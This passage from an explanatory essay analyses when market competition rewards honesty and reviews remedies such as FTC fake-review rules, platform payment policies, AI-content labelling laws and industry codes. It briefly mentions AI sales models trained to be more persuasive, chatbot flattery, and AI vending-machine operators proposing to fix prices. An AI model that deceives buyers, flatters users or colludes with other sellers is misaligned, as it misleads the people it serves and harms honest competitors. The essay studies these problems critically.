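The effects differed between designs far more than chance would explain. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.169, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 percent of designs like these. Seven individual results pointed clearly or fairly clearly to worse behaviour, and two to better. Whether a design measured cheating, offered prize money, or let bad behaviour help people win together explained only about 6 percent of the variation, although the study had limited power to detect such differences.

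Even this small average may be slightly too high. In four designs, dropout rates differed noticeably between the two groups, and excluding those designs lowers the estimated effect to 0.066. The half of the designs that the teams had rated higher for quality provided no clear evidence of harm.

These results are evidence against the idea that competition reliably corrupts people, but they are weaker evidence about markets for information. The participants were strangers who competed briefly online, so they had little reputation to protect. The puzzle solvers also had no audience that could reward an honest rival. And competition could have a small effect on the average person but a large effect on a market in which the least scrupulous sellers grow fastest.

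Huber and colleagues also cite economists who argue that competitive pressure encourages child labour, tax evasion and corruption. Customers can't see these practices in the product, so a company that avoids them has the same hidden-quality problem as a publisher that pays for reporting.

Whether competition rewards honesty therefore depends less on the number of speakers than on their interests and on what the audience can check.

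| | Competition favours honesty | Competition favours dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers' interests | Whatever the truth is, some speaker gains by revealing it | All speakers gain by hiding the same thing |
| Evidence | Speakers can prove claims about one another | Each speaker controls the evidence about itself, or can fake it |
| Number of sources people use | Several | One |
| What people want | Accuracy | Agreement |
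| Feedback | Errors come to light soon enough to hurt the speaker | Errors rarely come to light |
| How people choose a speaker | By how well its advice turned out | By how much they enjoyed hearing it |

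## What could stop the slide

Even where competition favours dishonesty, outsiders can change the payoffs, as the warrants did in the simulated markets. A remedy can reduce the gain from lying, help the audience recognize lies, or let competitors hold one another to a promise.

### Making lies less profitable

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whether a person or a program writes the sales pitch. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, published a rule against writing fake reviews, paying for positive ones or suppressing negative ones. The rule lets the agency go straight to federal court and seek more than $53,000 for each violation, according to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). The FTC's reasoning resembles the pressure premise. It writes that companies that fake reviews "hurt honest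 competitors who work hard to comply with the law" (quoted in Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*, 2026).

The news game from earlier shows how large a fine has to be to deter exaggeration. An outlet gains 2 by exaggerating if its rival is honest, and 1 if its rival exaggerates too. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected fine is below 1, both outlets still exaggerate. If it is above 2, honesty is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, the game becomes chicken, and the market settles with one honest outlet and one exaggerator, so weak enforcement can reduce dishonesty without ending it.

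Fines also work through selection, even if no editor responds to them. When 99 percent of outlets are honest, an expected fine of 2 cuts an exaggerator's average earnings from 6.96 to 4.96, just below an honest outlet's 4.97, so exaggerators become rarer instead of taking over.

American fines are large enough to deter a seller from posting a few fake reviews, but they can fail to deter the large schemes that AI makes cheap, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a fake review earns a seller $50, the maximum fine of $53,088 would deter it even if the FTC caught only one in a thousand. But suppose a company with $500,000 posts 10,000 fake reviews and earns another $500,000. If the FTC either catches the whole scheme or misses it, even a fine that takes everything the company has will deter it only if the chance of getting caught is above one half.

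Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a case of this kind. In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which advertised local home repairs. According to the complaint, the company employed no technicians, invented local business listings, and filled them with five-star reviews that it bought or that its staff and their relatives wrote. These were allegations in a new case. TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, recently settled similar charges.

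The FTC took action against Rytr, an AI writing service, over a tool that generated reviews. The agency alleged that the tool added specific details users had never supplied, so anyone who posted the results would be posting false reviews. Rytr accepted a consent order in 2024, but the FTC cancelled it on its own initiative in December 2025, a move DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. Around the same time, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies about their use of reviews.

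One order against a maker of review-writing software can prevent thousands of fake reviews, whereas an agency with limited staff has to find the companies that post them one at a time. The complaint against Premium Home Service came about a year and a half after the FTC published its rule, while El and Zou needed only an hour or two to train a more persuasive sales model. There is still a reasonable case for leaving the software alone and pursuing the companies that post fakes, since an honest customer might also want help writing a review.

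The FTC's powers also cover only commerce, which includes El and Zou's sales pitches but not their campaign speeches. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and American law leaves most political falsehoods for opponents to answer. Sellers can also avoid the FTC by operating from abroad, by reopening under a new name, or by misleading customers with true statements.

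### Pay and ranking on platforms

Platforms can act faster than courts because they control the audience and much of the money. Since March 2024, Google's search rules have treated pages as spam if they are produced in bulk mainly to gain rankings, whether people or programs wrote them. YouTube does not pay creators a share of advertising revenue for repetitive videos, and in July 2025 it reworded that rule to clarify that it covers mass-produced ones.

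Chujyo and colleagues' model suggests that such rules could work even with poor detection. Paying every provider more doesn't prevent quality from collapsing when searching isn't worth the effort, but refusing to pay for some of the bad items might. In the version with 20 providers and 100 consumers, an item gets 50 views on average and earns 1 per view, and a good item costs 2 more to make. If the platform withheld payment for just over 4 percent of bad items, good ones would be more profitable even if no consumer searched for them. If it also withheld payment for some good items by mistake, the rate for bad items would have to be more than 4 percentage points higher than the rate for good ones.

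Even an accurate detector of AI text will flag honest and dishonest publishers equally often if both use AI equally often. A rule that penalizes flagged text would then do nothing to encourage honesty. It would only penalize people for using AI, including those who use it to write in a second language.

These rules reduce the platform's viewing time and hurt creators whose work it flags by mistake. Creators can evade the rules by varying their output or spreading it over many accounts. Platforms may also compete to be lax, because one that removes popular junk risks losing viewers to a rival that keeps it. Advertisers who dislike appearing next to junk give platforms a reason to be stricter.

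### Laws on labels and hidden marks

Labels give the audience more information without changing the payoff from lying. The European Union, California and China all now require some form of marking for AI-generated content.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2026 | August 2026, revised in September | September 2025 |
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio and video |
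| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Not required of AI providers | Required for AI content published online |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. The AI Omnibus law postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but left most of Article 50 on schedule, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The exception, which has now expired, gave providers of AI systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to start adding hidden marks, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* (2026).

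California changed its AI Transparency Act within weeks of it taking effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the revised law no longer requires companies to offer users a visible label. Companies must still include a hidden record of whose system made the content and when, and they must offer a free tool that reads it. The law now covers any system that the public in California can use, not only those with more than a million monthly users.

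In April 2026 Chinese regulators punished three online platforms for breaking the country's AI labelling rules, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The penalties included warnings and orders to fix the problem, and individuals responsible were also penalized. A broader campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million items by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That total includes violent and vulgar content and impersonations, so it doesn't measure how well the labelling rules work.

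Hidden marks are easy to lose. Many companies use a standard called C2PA, which attaches a signed record of an image's origin and edits to the file. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that taking a screenshot removes the record, as does posting the image on a platform that doesn't support the standard. Marks embedded in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but the generator has to add them.

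Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that most social media platforms relied on users to label their own realistic AI images. This can create another prisoner's dilemma. If a label makes a post less believable and nobody checks, each user does better by leaving it off, whatever the others do. An automatic mark from the image generator avoids this problem because the user doesn't have to add it.

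### Whether labels change what people believe

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which means that someone who saw the label would believe the claim less than someone who didn't about 54 percent of the time. Labeling the image as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

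The plain AI label made no clear difference to whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Platforms reward creators for engagement, so a creator keeps the same reward if people believe a post less but engage with it just as much.

Studies of AI labels on text conflict. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative British sample judged the same text less accurate when it carried an AI label. It made no significant difference whether the text argued for one side or presented both. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, and labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and 92 percent of those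 who saw a label believed it. The AI label in this study credited an "expert AI model", which may have reassured some readers.

Labelling AI images also has side effects. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 1,354 people judged true and false news posts, some with AI-generated images and others with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. People seem to have taken the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, though it only described the image's origin.

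The overall effect therefore depends on what share of false posts use AI images. Suppose labels lower belief in those posts by 10 percentage points and raise belief in other false posts by 3. Labels then reduce total belief in false posts only if more than 23 percent of them use AI images. The threshold would be higher if we also counted the true posts that people wrongly doubted.

Labels suit markets in which honest speakers lose because the audience can't tell them from dishonest ones. But an AI label doesn't help buyers tell an honest product description from an inflated one when both carry it. Labels help even less against chatbot flattery, since the user already knows that the chatbot is a machine.

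Records that show where genuine pictures come from may be more useful. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) says that large platforms must let users inspect these records from January 2027, and that cameras and similar devices will begin adding them in 2028. An honest photographer could then prove where a picture came from, much like the seller with a certified test result in Milgrom and Roberts' theory.

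Provenance records for pictures work well only when most honest people use them. Suppose 90 percent of the pictures in circulation are genuine and nobody can forge a record. If only a tenth of the genuine pictures have records, 89 percent of pictures without one are still genuine, so a missing record means little. If nine tenths have records, the figure falls to 47 percent, and viewers have good reason to be suspicious. Buyers of new cameras would pay for the system, and people would stop believing some genuine pictures that witnesses took on old phones. Even a perfect record can't stop someone from adding a false caption.

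### Agreements among competitors

Competitors who dislike a race can also agree to stop it. The commons example with thirty outlets shows why such agreements are fragile. An outlet that exaggerates gains 2 and causes 6 in damage, but all thirty outlets share the damage equally, so it bears only 0.2 itself.

Suppose all the outlets exaggerate at first, and then fifteen adopt a code of honesty. The damage to every outlet falls by 3. The members give up their gain of 2, so they come out 1 ahead, but the outlets that didn't join come out 3 ahead. A member that goes back to exaggerating would be 2.8 ahead instead of 1. A code with ten members or fewer isn't worth joining, because each member gives up at least as much as it gets back.

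The members could demand deposits, which cheats would forfeit if caught. If an auditor had an even chance of catching a cheat, a deposit of 4 would be enough, because the expected loss of 2 would exceed the 1.8 gained by cheating. A better auditor would allow a smaller deposit. Quicker detection helps too, as it does in the repeated game. The members could also agree that the code ends as soon as anyone breaks it. A cheat would then lose its gain of 1, but a single mistake could end the agreement for everyone.

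The largest recent example is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, which is backed by law and sets out ways to comply with Article 50. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they are complying, while companies that choose other methods have to convince the authorities that those methods are adequate. A company that leaves the code therefore still has to mark content, but has a harder time proving that it complies.

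This may explain why companies signed despite their misgivings. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* reports that Google warned more complex rules could undermine Europe's efforts to simplify regulation and become more competitive. Meta signed this code after refusing to sign a different European code on AI in 2025.

Companies can also agree on marking more easily than on honesty in advertising. A shared mark becomes more useful as more companies add it and more platforms can read it, so adopting it resembles a stag hunt. Massin (2026) says in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has worked with Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and others on transparency tools. A promise not to exaggerate is harder to keep because it is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

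Competition law can prevent such promises, since an agreement to restrain advertising can also protect the parties from competition. The California Dental Association's code of ethics banned misleading advertisements. The FTC argued that the association also used the code to stop dentists from truthfully advertising discounts or making claims about the quality of their work. In 1999 the US Supreme Court sent the case back for a fuller analysis. It reasoned that the restrictions might help patients, who find dentists' claims hard to check. A lower court then ruled for the association.

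The Court's argument was about hidden quality, so it could also support a code for AI-written advertising. Such a code would be safest if it banned only false statements about checkable facts, did not restrict prices and let any competitor join. The AI vending-machine operators that proposed fixing prices show why regulators are suspicious of sellers who agree to compete less.

### The case against strict rules

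Rules can protect large companies from small ones. If complying with a marking law costs $100,000 a year, that is 10 cents per user for a company with a million users and $10 per user for one with 10,000. California makes this problem worse by covering small companies, but exempting them would send anyone who wanted unmarked pictures to a small company's generator. California reduces the cost by letting companies use somebody else's verification tool. The European Commission says that about half of the signatories to its code are small, recently founded companies, though that share doesn't show how much they spend on compliance.

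Strict penalties can also discourage true speech. Suppose a false story earns a newspaper 2 units and a regulator catches one in 25 of them. The fine has to exceed 50 units to deter them. If the regulator also wrongly penalizes one true story in a hundred, that fine costs an honest newspaper more than 0.5 units per story on average. The newspaper will then drop true stories that earn less than that, which may include expensive investigations. A government that decides what counts as false can also abuse that power. China's figures for removed content don't show how many of the items were true.

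Heavy penalties for false claims raise concerns about censorship, so it is best to reserve them for claims that a court can reliably check, such as whether a repair company employs any technicians. Disclosure rules raise fewer of these concerns because they leave the speech in place. The European rules exempt AI-generated text on public matters from visible labels if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. IRIS's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that media organizations that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. A content farm could appoint an editor who approves everything, but readers and courts would at least know who was responsible, which may do more for honesty than a label.

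Governments might also weaken their rules to attract AI companies. Höltervennhoff and colleagues write that the Trump administration has revoked most safety measures to avoid hindering generative AI development, and the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI as part of an effort to simplify regulation. Neither decision proves that governments are racing one another, since governments also relax rules to please companies and voters at home.

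California and the European Union instead moved closer together on marking. The chairs of the European group that wrote the rules for AI providers said that California's law had played an "instrumental role" in their work and that the two sets of rules were aligned. The big AI companies want to serve both markets. California's law applies wherever a company is based if Californians can use its system, so a company couldn't avoid the law by moving to a laxer state unless it also gave up its Californian users.
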